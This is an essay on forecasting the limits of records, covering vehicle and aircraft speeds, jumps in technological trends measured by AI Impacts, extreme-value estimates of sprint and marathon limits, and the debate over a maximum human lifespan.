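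In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) restated his old argument for envelope curves, that an economy has inertia and so past trends are more likely to continue than not. By then he no longer trusted it, and wrote that American growth was almost certainly slowing and could soon stop altogether. A deep recession did follow in 2008, but by 2024 the American economy was about 40 per cent larger than in 2006. The inertia argument therefore proved more accurate than Ayres's doubts for a total such as national output, but it was much less accurate for top speeds.

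### Where the speed records stopped

| Category | Fastest up to the end of 2025 | Year | Miles an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle on land | ThrustSSC | 1997 | 763 |
| Jet aircraft, official record | SR-71 | 1976 | 2,193 |
| Crewed vehicle of any kind | Apollo 10 | 1969 | 24,791 |
| Uncrewed probe, relative to the Sun | Parker Solar Probe | 2024 | about 430,000 |

In *A New Phase in Aviation?*, Cockburn observed that military and civil aircraft had doubled their speed every decade for more than 50 years. He warned that economics had begun to dominate and that forecasters needed a new basis for prediction. His warning was sound, because doubling every decade from 30 miles an hour in 1903 gives about 4,700 in 1976, more than twice the actual record, and about 150,000 in 2026.

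The 1976 record date makes progress in aircraft speed seem to have continued for longer than it did. The SR-71, the reconnaissance aircraft that set the record, had first flown in 1964, and 1976 is when its speed was officially timed. The rocket-powered X-15 reached 4,520 miles an hour in 1967, but it does not count in the same category because a bomber carried it aloft.

Airliner speeds stopped rising sooner. The Boeing engineer Romberg expected supersonic transports to carry most long-haul traffic. From the 1970s Concorde crossed the Atlantic in a little over three hours, but it made its last flight in 2003. The Boeing 787 cruises at about Mach 0.85, about the same as the 747 in 1970 and hardly faster than the jets of the early 1960s. In June 2025 an American executive order required the aviation regulator to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land, but no supersonic airliner had entered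 service by the end of that year.

Only the last row of the table continues the old curve's rise, and it uses a different standard from the earlier rows. The Parker Solar Probe carries nobody, gains most of its speed by falling towards the Sun, and has its speed measured relative to the Sun. By that measure, everyone on Earth is travelling at about 67,000 miles an hour. The probe still reaches less than a thousandth of the speed of light.

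The Technium's *Plateau of Progress* discusses a chart by George Whitesides, then head of the space tourism company Virgin Galactic, which shows vehicle speeds levelling off in recent decades. Whitesides noted that if tenfold increases resumed, vehicles could reach the speed of light by 2060. The article argues that this is unlikely because energy-based technologies do not improve as fast as information-based ones.

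### Jumps measured in years

Speed records might be unrepresentative. AI Impacts, a research group that wanted to know whether AI progress might jump, collected a wider set of 37 or 38 technological trends, depending on the count. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600, and five years later a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years.

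*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that qualified as both large and robust jumps. The researchers called a jump large if it came to at least 100 years, and robust if they judged it to lie clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Structure height | over 1,000 |
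| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
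| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Land speed is missing from the list. Measured against a straight line through all the records, it had no jump of ten years or more. When AI Impacts treated the series as several straight segments, it found four jumps, the largest of 25 years. The slope changed more, rising from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year around the time jet-propelled cars arrived. That pace was brief, and after passing 600 miles an hour in 1965, the record gained only about another 160 in the next 32 years. The air speed record had one jump, of 19 years, when the Fairey Delta 2 flew in 1956, and the record's slope rose from 16 to 129 miles an hour per year.

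Such changes of pace were common. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change, and in 14 of these at least one coincided with a jump. Grace suggested that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, though she called this a quick observation that needed checking. Judging by the speed records, the fast period may not last long.

About 32 per cent of the trends had a large robust jump, but AI Impacts had looked for trends likely to contain one, so the figure is at best a rough upper limit for technology in general. Old data are also sparse, and two little-known eighteenth-century cotton gins appear as jumps of over a thousand years each, perhaps because nobody recorded the machines in between. Grace expected many small errors, but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

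The choice of measure matters even more. The Eiffel Tower represented about 10,000 years of progress at the previous rate in the height of the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years in the height of the tallest structure standing at the time. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, a jump of 400 years if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for all ships, had in fact followed something closer to a hyperbola that pointed to infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Ship sizes did not keep following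 the curve, and by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

### Why a record stops

**Physics** can stop a record, but often the obstacle belongs to one design or material. Air that piles up against the front of an aircraft gets hotter as the aircraft goes faster. Its temperature in kelvins is roughly

T × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air and M is the Mach number. At −56 °C, typical of high altitude, this gives about 120 °C at Mach 2, 390 °C at Mach 3.2 and 1,500 °C at Mach 6. Ordinary aluminium alloys weaken not far above the first figure, which is why Concorde stopped near Mach 2 and the SR-71 was mostly titanium. Novick and Pardee (1969), in *Reducing Lead-Time Through Improved Technological Forecasting*, made the general point that engines may limit aircraft at one range of speeds and heat-resistant materials at a higher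 one. A trend in speed alone does not reveal that the limiting part has changed.

Apparent physical limits can also be wrong. Physicists thought the standard theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins, but in 1987 YBa2Cu3O7 superconducted at over 90. The speed of light is a much more certain limit, but no vehicle has come close enough for it to explain any of the stalls in the table of speed records.

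**Cost** is usually the first limit reached. If air density and the drag coefficient stay the same, drag grows with the square of speed and the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube, so doubling the speed takes eight times the power. Flying higher, in thinner air, reduces drag, but Concorde still burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a 747. Cost can also limit the largest AI training runs.

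**Lack of demand** can leave a record unbroken even when engineers could beat it and somebody could afford the attempt. The *Great Eastern* was designed to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough traffic on that route. It ran at a loss for years and ended up laying telegraph cables. New demand can also restart a series of records suddenly. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles high when the previous known record was about one mile. It was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace thought such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone found it worth building.

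These reasons overlap in practice. In *thechnology*, a 1997 online argument, one participant held that airliner speeds would have stayed on the old curve without the oil embargo and the bans on supersonic flight over land, so their failure to do so was "not a matter of technology". Another replied that exponential growth often ends at unexpected barriers, and that the kind of barrier makes no difference. The second view is right for scoring an old forecast, but the kind of barrier matters a great deal for making a new one, because laws can change within a year and fuel prices can fall, while physical limits do not move. All three produce the same flat line on a chart of records, so forecasters need information on costs, orders and unbuilt designs to tell them apart.

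### Too high and too low

Extrapolating the record for the tallest structure would have given forecasts that were far too low before the Egyptian pyramids and far too high after them. By Grace's figures, the record had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13 when the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres, a height that would have taken another 43,000 years at the old rate. Five successive pyramids then raised the record to 146.5 metres in about a century. Extending that rate would have predicted a structure more than five kilometres high by 1311, nearly four thousand years later, when Lincoln Cathedral became the first building to overtake the Great Pyramid. Nothing exceeded the pyramid by more than 20 per cent until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

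Extrapolations of Atlantic crossing times went wrong in the same two ways. Do the Math's *Ruthless Extrapolation* finds that ships' crossing speed rose by 1.2 per cent a year for a few hundred years, which would give a 37-hour crossing by 2012. The arrival of aircraft made that forecast far too slow. Aircraft speed then rose by 5.7 per cent a year, which would give a 19-minute crossing by 2012, but by then passengers could no longer cross even in Concorde's three hours.

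A forecaster could have predicted some of the jumps by watching vehicles that did not yet hold the record. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aircraft kept getting faster while their range grew, so when two British airmen made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The same pattern occurred with rockets. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so crossing the Atlantic requires a launch speed of about 7,000 knots, far above that of any aircraft of the 1950s. Grace argues that anyone following rocket speeds separately could have predicted a jump once those speeds approached that threshold. The record for crossings contained no sign of it, because no rocket had flown far enough to enter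 the series until August 1957.

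## Running records: the 100 metres and the marathon

Athletics suits extreme value theory better than vehicle speed does, because the competitor is always a human on foot and governing bodies publish thousands of times besides the record. Forecasters have used two methods. One is to fit a curve to the sequence of records or winning times and extend it to a future date. The other is to fit the tail of many athletes' best times and estimate its endpoint, which here means the fastest time possible under present conditions.

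### The fastest possible 100 metres

Einmahl and Magnus (2006), two econometricians at Tilburg University, applied the second method to 28 events in *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory*. They asked what the ultimate record would be "given today's state of the art", meaning the knowledge, equipment and drug rules of the time. For the men's 100 metres they used the personal bests of 970 athletes, the slowest of which was 10.30 seconds. Tilburg University announced their estimate, 9.29 seconds, when the world record was 9.77. The published version of the paper followed in 2008.

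Einmahl and Smeets (2011), in *Ultimate 100m world records through extreme-value theory*, made the next estimate using newer data, personal bests set between January 1991 and June 2008. They chose how many fast times to fit by minimising the expected error in the shape parameter, a more formal procedure than the earlier paper's search for a range in which the estimates were stable. They estimated the ultimate record at 9.51 seconds.

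Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, used 25,244 times by 5,618 men from 1991 to 2023, with up to five annual bests from each man. They gave each athlete a separate distribution with its own endpoint, instead of assuming that all times come from one distribution, and defined the ultimate record as the fastest of these endpoints. The data strongly support this change. For a time among the fastest 1,000, on average 63 per cent of the same man's other times were also among the fastest 1,000. If all the sprinters were alike, the figure would be about 4 per cent. Because the same men run many of the fastest times, the number of fast times varies less from sample to sample, which cuts the variance of the estimate by about 35 per cent.

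Their estimate was 9.56 seconds, with a 95 per cent lower confidence bound of 9.49. They point out that 9.56 is a 50 per cent bound, so somebody may well beat it. Both figures allow only for sampling error. The model pools 33 years of sprinting as if conditions had stayed the same, and it treats each athlete's annual bests as independent draws from a fixed distribution.

Usain Bolt's 9.58, run in Berlin in August 2009, is a useful test of only some of these estimates. It is consistent with a limit of 9.29, but so is almost any imaginable sprint. It is a harder test of the 9.51 estimate, whose data ended 14 months before the race, when the record was 9.72. That estimate left room for an improvement of 0.21 seconds, and Bolt's time was 0.14 seconds below the old record, still within the limit. The 9.56 estimate includes Bolt's run in its data, so only future races can test it.

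| Estimate | Times used | Men's limit | Women's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einmahl and Magnus | Personal bests to 2005 | 9.29 | 10.11 |
| Einmahl and Smeets | Personal bests, 1991 to June 2008 | 9.51 | 10.33 |
| Einmahl and He | Up to five annual bests each, 1991 to 2023 | 9.56 | 10.34 |

The estimated limit for the men's 100 metres got slower even though the men were running faster. In the bachelor's thesis *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory* (2017), Gruisen found the same pattern with personal bests up to May 2017, which gave a limit of 9.55 seconds, and traced it to the shape parameter. Einmahl and Magnus had estimated a shape of −0.11, and Gruisen got −0.29. With the same threshold and scale, that change moves the endpoint from 9.1 scale units beyond the threshold to 3.4. Gruisen's explanation is that most of the newly added athletes had fairly modest times, which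 left the top few more isolated and made the tail look shorter.

Endpoint estimates in athletics can be very unstable. In *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics*, Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana (2011) fitted a GEV distribution to personal bests in indoor events. The fitted limit equalled the existing record in the 60 metres hurdles but was about 20 seconds faster in the 1,500 metres. They rejected that model for all six events they studied. They then tested more flexible methods on simulated data and called the behaviour of the endpoint estimates "quite erratic".

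### The Olympic final of 2156

Curve-fitting has a much worse reputation in sprinting, largely because of a one-page article in *Nature*. In *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, Tatem, Guerra and colleagues (2004) plotted a century of winning times in the Olympic 100 metres and fitted one straight line to the men's times and another to the women's. The women's line was steeper, and the two crossed just before the 2156 Games, for which the projected winning times were 8.079 seconds for women and 8.098 for men. The 95 per cent interval for the crossing ran from 2064 to 2788.

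They had tried curves with more parameters and found no significant improvement over straight lines. But a straight line and a slowly flattening curve can fit a few dozen scattered points about equally well and still give very different predictions for 2156. In *Sprint research runs into a credibility gap*, a reply in *Nature*, Rice (2004) complained that the forecast did not mention that, at a constant slope, the women's winning time reaches zero seconds in about 2636. The stated interval for the crossing extends 152 years beyond that date.

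Another reply in *Nature* noted that the mean of the ten best times in each year would provide 40 times as much data, and that those times clearly follow a curve. It also argued that a whole sport should improve by smaller and smaller amounts, just as a fourth weekly training session helps an athlete less than the third did.

The article also forecast the 2008 Games, and both winning times fell within its margins of error. It gave 9.73 ± 0.14 seconds for the men and 10.57 ± 0.23 for the women, and the winners ran 9.69 and 10.78. By 2024 the lines had fallen to 9.55 and 10.30, but the winners in Paris ran 9.79 and 10.72. The men's line was by then below the limit that Einmahl and He estimated for the fastest sprinter alive.

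The gap between men and women had stopped closing before anyone drew the trend lines. Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, found that in every Olympic running event from the 100 metres to the marathon, the gap between the two world records is about the same as in 1990. He accuses Tatem and colleagues of cherry-picking because they used only one result per Games. *Expanding the Gap* finds that the difference among the top 20 sprinters in the 100 metres was 9.75 to 11 per cent between 2001 and 2020 and changed little. It suggests that doping may have made the gap artificially narrow in the 1980s, before random testing began in 1989. If so, part of the steepness of the women's line came from doping, which testing later made harder.

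Adding a floor to the curve removes the absurdity but does not make the forecast reliable. *Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games* fits Olympic winning times to curves with a limiting value for each sex, and concludes that women will always be slower, with the gap settling at about 14 per cent. That is well above the present gap, so the forecast can be right only if women lose ground to men.

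### A marathon limit that lasted until 2008

Einmahl and Magnus used 1,546 personal bests for the men's marathon. In the early version of their paper, they estimated that men could take no more than 49 seconds off the record, which was then 2:04:55, according to Tilburg University. That makes the limit 2:04:06, the same figure Gruisen reprints from the published paper.

Haile Gebrselassie, an Ethiopian who had moved up from track racing, lowered the record to 2:04:26 in Berlin in 2007. The published paper rated the men's marathon record at 0.95 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.95 means that a new group of the same size, from the same distribution, would contain on average only about 0.05 runners faster than the record. In September 2008, the year of publication, Gebrselassie ran 2:03:59, becoming the first man under 2:04 (Juck and Eder, 2022) and beating the limit by 7 seconds.

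The qualification "given today's state of the art" formally saves the estimate, because it restricts the limit to the methods of about 2005. But the limit was probably too tight even for those methods, perhaps because track runners like Gebrselassie were still moving into the event. It is hard to name a change in the three years before the limit was broken that was big enough to explain the miss, and carbon-plated shoes were still nine years away. The qualification also makes the estimate hard to refute, since its defenders can attribute any faster time to new methods.

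Gruisen repeated the analysis with data on 2,223 men up to May 2017 and estimated a limit of 1:59:55, more than four minutes faster than the earlier estimate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1:57:00 to 2:02:09. For women, the estimated limit became slower, going from Einmahl and Magnus's 2:06:35 to 2:15:17, only eight seconds faster than Paula Radcliffe's record. Two years later, Brigid Kosgei ran 2:14:04, which was faster than Gruisen's estimated limit.

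### Odds on a two-hour marathon

Simon Angus, an economist at Monash University in Melbourne, went back to fitting a curve in *A Statistical Timetable for the Sub-2-Hour Marathon* (2019), using only the official world records since 1950. He treats a record like a technology. Small innovations in training, food and equipment arrive at a steady rate, but each brings a smaller gain than the last, so the record approaches a limit.

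The simplest curve with this property is

T(t) = L + A × e^(−kt)

where T is the average record time in year t, L is the limit, A is the initial distance from the limit and k determines how fast that distance shrinks. Actual records scatter around the curve. If the scatter is normal, a time with odds of 1 in 10 lies 1.28 standard deviations below the curve, and one with odds of 1 in 4 lies 0.67 below. Each level of odds therefore has its own line, its own date for breaking two hours and its own limiting time.

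Angus's line for times with a 1-in-10 chance crossed two hours in May 2032. Monash University's *Stopwatch set for milestone marathon in 2032* gives the limiting time as 1:58:05. Its headline and The Irish Times' *Experts predict first sub two-hour marathon will come in 2032* both left out the odds, making an event with a 1-in-10 chance sound certain.

He reran the model after each new record. The revisions appear in Open Forum's *The quest for the two hour marathon* (2022) and in two Monash Lens articles, *Marathon under two hours is closer than ever* (2023) and *Kenya’s Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier*. Marathon Handbook's *Can We Calculate The Limits Of Human Performance?* gives the original 1-in-4 date.

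| Latest record in the model | Two hours at 1 in 10 | Two hours at 1 in 4 | Limiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kipchoge, 2:01:39 (2018) | May 2032 | March 2054 | 1:58:05 |
| Kipchoge, 2:01:09 (2022) | April 2023 | November 2031 | – |
| Kiptum, 2:00:35 (2023) | – | March 2027 | 1:55:40 |
| Sawe, 1:59:30 (2026) | – | – | 1:54:00 |

In the 2023 revision, just two new records moved the forecast date at 1-in-4 odds from 2054 to 2027. People usually describe the revision as a move from 2032 to 2027, but those two dates have different odds.

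The predicted dates change so much because the lines are nearly flat. On the original 1-in-10 line, the time was 2:00:32 in September 2022 and 2:00:00 in May 2032, a fall of about 3.3 seconds a year. Lowering that line by 30 seconds, or 0.4 per cent of the running time, makes it reach two hours nine years earlier. This is roughly what happened when Angus added Kipchoge's 2022 record.

On 26 April 2026, Sabastian Sawe of Kenya won the London Marathon in 1:59:30. World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) confirms it as the first record-eligible marathon under two hours. Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia finished in 1:59:41 and Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda in 2:00:28, so three men beat the old record in one race. A list of world records includes only Sawe's time, but the three times together suggest that something the runners shared, such as the weather or the shoes, contributed to the record along with Sawe's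 exceptional ability.

Using the 2023 version of his model, Angus calculated that the chance of a time just under two hours on that day was 1 in 4.29, and the chance of 1:59:30 was 1 in 7.4. He had been more pessimistic himself, and recalled thinking, "There's no way they'll do sub-2" (Associated Press, *Lowering the marathon mark*, 2026).

### Was the 2032 forecast wrong?

Angus's 2019 model put the chance of a sub-two-hour marathon at about 3 per cent in 2020 and 10 per cent in 2032. 220 Triathlon's *How likely was Sabastian Sawe’s world record at the London Marathon* (2026) gives 5 per cent for 2024. Interpolating between these figures, and allowing one independent chance a year, gives a total of about 28 per cent by the end of 2026. The first such run came six years before 2032, but Angus never gave 2032 as the expected date, and an event with a 28 per cent chance is not surprising.

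The weakness of that sum is its assumption of one chance a year. The model describes how records scatter around their trend, but it leaves out every race that did not produce a record, so it cannot show how many serious attempts are made each year. With five independent chances a year at 1 in 10 each, the yearly chance would be 41 per cent, and someone would probably have run under two hours well before 2032. A forecast stated as odds needs to specify both the event and the number of attempts.

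There is also some evidence that the trend was too slow. The three records after 2018 had odds of roughly 1 in 4, 1 in 10 and 1 in 7.4 when they were set, each based on a fit that excluded the new record. If the three were independent, results at least this surprising would occur about 8 per cent of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The same model erred in the opposite direction for women. It put the chance of a time under 2:10 above 1 in 10 from January 1996, but nobody ran one until Ruth Chepngetich's 2:09:56 in 2024. She was later banned for three years after testing positive for a diuretic. Angus blames the delay on unequal opportunities for women, especially in Africa. He may be right, but a forecaster could not have inferred this from the records alone.

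The estimated limiting time is less reliable than the odds. Between 2018 and 2026 the record fell by 2 minutes 9 seconds and the estimated limit fell by 4 minutes 5 seconds, so the gap between them grew from 3:34 to 5:30. Angus says that new records have a large effect on the forecast and that the limit may be hundreds of years away. He told the Associated Press that he did not expect to see a 1:54 marathon in his children's lifetime, so no result in the near future can test the estimate.

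### Shoes and a moving limit

Extreme value theory can also produce forecasts for specific dates if the distribution can change over time. Arderiu and de Fondeville (2021), in *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon*, started with the 100 best men and 100 best women of each year from 2001 to 2019 over 10 kilometres, the half marathon and the marathon. For each sex and distance, they kept the 200 fastest times overall and fitted a peaks-over-threshold model. Its parameters could change steadily over the years and also shift in a single step in 2018, when elite runners widely adopted shoes with a light, springy foam sole and a curved carbon plate.

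In this model, the steady trend lowered the fastest possible men's marathon time by 15 seconds a year, from 1:59:43 in 2019 to 1:58:13 in 2025. The shoe effect was statistically significant in every event except the men's half marathon, and was much larger for women than for men. It raised the chance of a new men's marathon record in 2021 by about 10 percentage points.

Arderiu and de Fondeville's model put the chance of a sub-two-hour marathon in the single year 2030 at just over 50 per cent with the new shoes and about 40 per cent without them. This is a smaller difference than one might expect, since other studies they cite put the benefit to elite runners at between 1 and 3 per cent, and even 1 per cent is more than a minute in a marathon. The model had only two years of times with the new shoes, and it assumed that everyone wore them from 2018 and nobody did before. Its estimate of the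 shoes' effect therefore includes the effect of anything else that changed in 2018, while its trend may have absorbed some of the shoes' effect.

Their forecast for the men did well. It gave about a 10 per cent chance of a sub-two-hour marathon before 2025 and 50 per cent before 2028, with 2027 as the expected date. That put about 40 per cent of the probability in 2025 to 2027, and London was in 2026. They criticised Angus for relying on 26 data points, and their larger dataset gave the sharper forecast for this event.

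The women's forecast from the same model failed. It put the expected wait for the next marathon record at 15 years and the fastest possible time in 2025 at 2:12:55, with an interval reaching down to 2:12:06. In September 2023, Tigst Assefa ran 2:11:53, 13 seconds faster than the interval's lower limit. More data had narrowed the interval but had not made the assumptions about the trend any safer.

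### What else made marathons faster

In Vienna in October 2019, Eliud Kipchoge had already run a marathon in 1:59:40 under different conditions, behind rotating pacemakers and with drinks handed over from bicycles. The time did not count as a record because the race broke several rules. It was 3 seconds faster than the limit that Arderiu and de Fondeville estimated for official races that year, and almost two minutes faster than Kipchoge's official record from the year before.

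Training and food have also improved, though nobody has measured their separate contributions to the record. Arderiu and de Fondeville attribute their steady trend to technique and training, but the trend depends only on time, so it would include the effect of any gradual cause. Sawe reportedly took in about 115 grams of carbohydrate an hour in London, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The day was also mild, and Citius Mag notes that the breeze was a net tailwind. The October race in Chicago, historically a faster course, was won in 2:01:09, according to World Athletics' *Feysa and Kipruto triumph in swift Chicago races* (2026).

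The best time can also fall because more athletes compete or because good athletes switch from other events. Kejelcha, for example, had held the world indoor record for the mile before he ran his first official marathon in London. Arderiu and de Fondeville assumed a roughly constant number of races each year, so their trend may include the effect of extra attempts.

Doping can shift the distribution of times in either direction, because testing can improve as well as fall behind. Florence Griffith-Joyner set the women's 100-metre record of 10.49 seconds in 1988, the year before random testing began. Einmahl and He left it out because their data start in 1991, and the fastest time in their women's sample is 10.54. Their limit of 10.34 is faster than Griffith-Joyner's time, but no woman had broken the record by the end of 2023.

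Some of these conditions are rules. In January 2020 World Athletics banned road shoes with soles thicker than 40 millimetres or more than one carbon plate. Four of the first five men in London wore a 97-gram shoe with a 39-millimetre sole, according to Citius Mag (2026). If officials allowed thicker soles, or drinks delivered by bicycle, the fastest possible marathon time would change immediately, even with the same runners, and we could not tell from the old times by how much.

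## The oldest person and the longest-lived country

Two yearly records of longevity, the age of the oldest person to die and the highest national life expectancy, are drawn from much the same deaths. Both rose for most of the twentieth century. The national record stayed close to a straight line for 160 years. Researchers have disputed whether the individual record stopped rising in about 1995, and much of that dispute concerns one woman, Jeanne Calment.

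Jeanne Calment died in the south of France in August 1997, aged 122 years and 164 days. Nobody else has a validated age of 120 or more, and her record still stood in December 2026. In 2018 two Russian researchers argued that her daughter had taken over her identity in the 1930s, but most specialists reject this.

### A ceiling at 115

In *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan*, Dong, Milholland and Vijg (2016) used the International Database on Longevity, a collection of individually checked ages. They took data on 534 people from France, Japan, Britain and the United States who had lived to at least 110 and died between 1968 and 2006, then kept only the oldest person to die in each year.

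On a chart, these yearly maxima seemed to level off around 1995, so Dong and colleagues fitted one straight line up to 1994 and another from 1995. The first line rose by 0.15 years per year. The second fell by 0.28, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). They described the later period as a plateau at 114.9 years, with a 95 per cent interval from 113.1 to 116.7, and estimated that the chance of anyone dying at over 125 in a given year was less than 1 in 10,000. The ages of the second to fifth oldest people to die each year showed the same pattern. Dong and colleagues concluded that the maximum human lifespan is "fixed and subject to natural constraints".

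Jan Vijg, the senior author, was blunter in The New York Times (2016): "Humans will never get older than 115." Emma Morano, an Italian, was already 116 at the time.

### What the second line rests on

The second line is fitted to only 12 points. The 95 per cent interval for its slope, calculated from the published slope and correlation, runs from a fall of 0.80 years per year to a rise of 0.25. That range includes the earlier rise of 0.15, so the line alone cannot show that the rise had stopped.

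Brown, Albers and Ritchie (2017), in *Contesting the evidence for limited human lifespan*, objected that Dong and colleagues had used the same data to choose the break and to test it. They also recalculated the lines after changing only Calment's data. If she had died at 114, the most common value in the series, the difference between the two slopes would no longer be significant (p rises from 0.02 to 0.09). If she had died at her actual age but in 2004 instead of 1997, the second line would rise. The apparent decline therefore depends on the year she died, although Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Maximum Human Lifespan Has Already Been Reached, Einstein Researchers Conclude* (2016) describes her as a statistical outlier.

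The samples were also uneven. Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, pointed out that France and the United States drop out of the database after 2003. In 2007 these two countries had 62 per cent of all living people with a validated age of 110 or more. Newman and Easteal also checked a second, worldwide list. Its yearly maximum fell significantly after 1995, but the trend was no longer significant when they excluded Calment (p = 0.9).

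Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, showed how much the changing sample matters. The number of deaths in the combined data ranged up to 42 a year, and the yearly maximum went up and down with it. After 110, ages at death fit an exponential distribution with a mean of about 1.34 further years. The expected oldest age among n deaths is then

110 + 1.34 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n)

This gives 113.1 for 5 deaths and 115.6 for 35. The number of American deaths after age 110 rose by about 30 in the early 1990s. Ordinary regression treats each yearly maximum as an equally good measurement of the same thing, so a change in the number of deaths appears as a change in human lifespan.

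According to Medical News Today, Maarten Rozing and colleagues tested the method on winning Olympic long jumps, splitting them at 1991, the year of the last world record. The jumps improved up to 1991 and got worse afterwards, but without the split they improved over the whole period. Splitting a series at its highest point tends to produce a decline afterwards because of regression to the mean.

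### The authors' reply

Vijg and his colleagues replied that the long jump does have a mechanical limit, and that they had found the same plateau in both lists of very old people, though the lists contain many of the same people. In *"Best-Guess" MRAD Provides Robust Evidence for a Limit to Human Lifespan* (2017), they used a segmented regression to estimate the year of the break in a revised list, and it again fell in the mid-1990s. This answers the complaint that they had picked 1995 by eye, but it doesn't correct for the number of deaths each year.

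In their fullest answer, *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018) wrote that by "limit" they meant both the level around which the yearly maximum age at death fluctuates, about 115, and the age that almost nobody will pass, about 125. They said they had never meant an age at which death is certain. They proposed the term *effective limit* for the age beyond which the chance of survival is below a stated small number. They wrote that if the yearly risk of death is constant, an unlimited lifespan is like unlimited winnings at roulette, possible in theory but not something to plan on.

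This definition is reasonable and removes much of the disagreement. But an effective limit depends on how many people reach 110, as Milholland and colleagues partly acknowledged when they wrote that it varies with population. Under the exponential distribution above, the yearly chance of a death beyond 125 is about 1 in 1,800 if 40 people a year die after reaching 110, and about 1 in 100 if 750 do. A plateau in the yearly maximum should therefore not last while the number of very old people keeps growing.

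It did not last. The oldest people known to have died in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 were 119, 118, 117 and 116, and even the youngest of the four, at 116.9, was above the interval that Dong and colleagues gave for the plateau. (A straight line through those four deaths falls by almost a year per year, which says more about lines through maxima than about longevity.)

### A coin toss after 110

Rootzén and Zholud applied extreme value theory to 566 people in the database who had died after turning 110 and whose ages had passed its strictest checks. The database mostly includes people who died within set years, which vary by country, and this distorts the ages. For example, someone who turned 110 near the end of the period appears only if they died soon afterwards. Rootzén and Zholud corrected for this. Without the correction, the Japanese data alone seemed to show a limit of 116.0 years, and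 the French data seemed to show a risk of death that falls with age.

With the correction, the fitted shape was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.06, so they could not reject an exponential tail. The chance of surviving each further year after 110 was 47 per cent, with an interval from 44 to 50. (Their abstract mistakenly gives 47 per cent as the risk of dying.) They found no significant difference in survival after 110 between men and women, between countries, or between earlier and later deaths, although about ten times as many women as men reach that age.

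A constant risk of death means that there is no maximum age, though high ages quickly become very unlikely. If the yearly chance of survival is rounded to one half, a person of 110 has about one chance in a million of reaching 130 and one in a trillion of reaching 150. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet the demographer S. Jay Olshansky that somebody then alive would reach 150. Austad is relying on new drugs against ageing, because at present death rates he would almost certainly lose.

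Rootzén and Zholud also forecast that the oldest person to die between 2018 and 2042 in western Europe, North America or Japan would be between 119 and 128. Kane Tanaka of Japan died in April 2022 at 119 years and 107 days, so the maximum age has already reached the forecast range and could still rise before the end of 2042.

Their estimates of future deaths after age 110 also fit the recent maximum ages. They projected between about 3,000 and 19,000 such deaths over those 25 years, depending on whether the number grows linearly or exponentially. That averages 120 to 750 a year, for which the formula gives a typical yearly maximum age between 117 and 120. An increase in the number of people who reach 110 is therefore enough to explain the recent deaths at 116 to 119, without any improvement in survival after 110.

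### Does the Dutch limit hold?

Einmahl, Einmahl and de Haan (2017), in *Limits to Human Life Span Through Extreme Value Theory*, reached the opposite conclusion with far more data. They used about 285,000 Dutch residents who died between 1986 and 2015 at 92 or older, with ages recorded in days. They found a finite limit to life span for both sexes in all 30 years. The limit showed no trend, although the number of people reaching 95 had almost tripled. Tilburg University (2017) gave the limits as 115.7 years for women and 114.1 for men.

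The main weakness of the analysis is its starting age. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Human mortality at extreme age*, noted that 97 per cent of these people had died by 101, and 99.5 per cent by 107. The risk of death certainly rises between 92 and 105. A generalised Pareto distribution can represent a rising risk only if it has an endpoint, so a fit to those ages will produce a limit whether or not the risk later flattens. The analysis also grouped people by year of death without correcting for the selection this causes.

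*Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the Dutch data. The fitted shape rose steadily towards zero as the starting age increased, a sign that the lower starting ages were too low. The paper then combined data from several countries.

| Ages in the fit | Estimated limit | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 105 and over | about 135 | 131 to 143 |
| 108 and over | about 147 | 133 to more than 180 |
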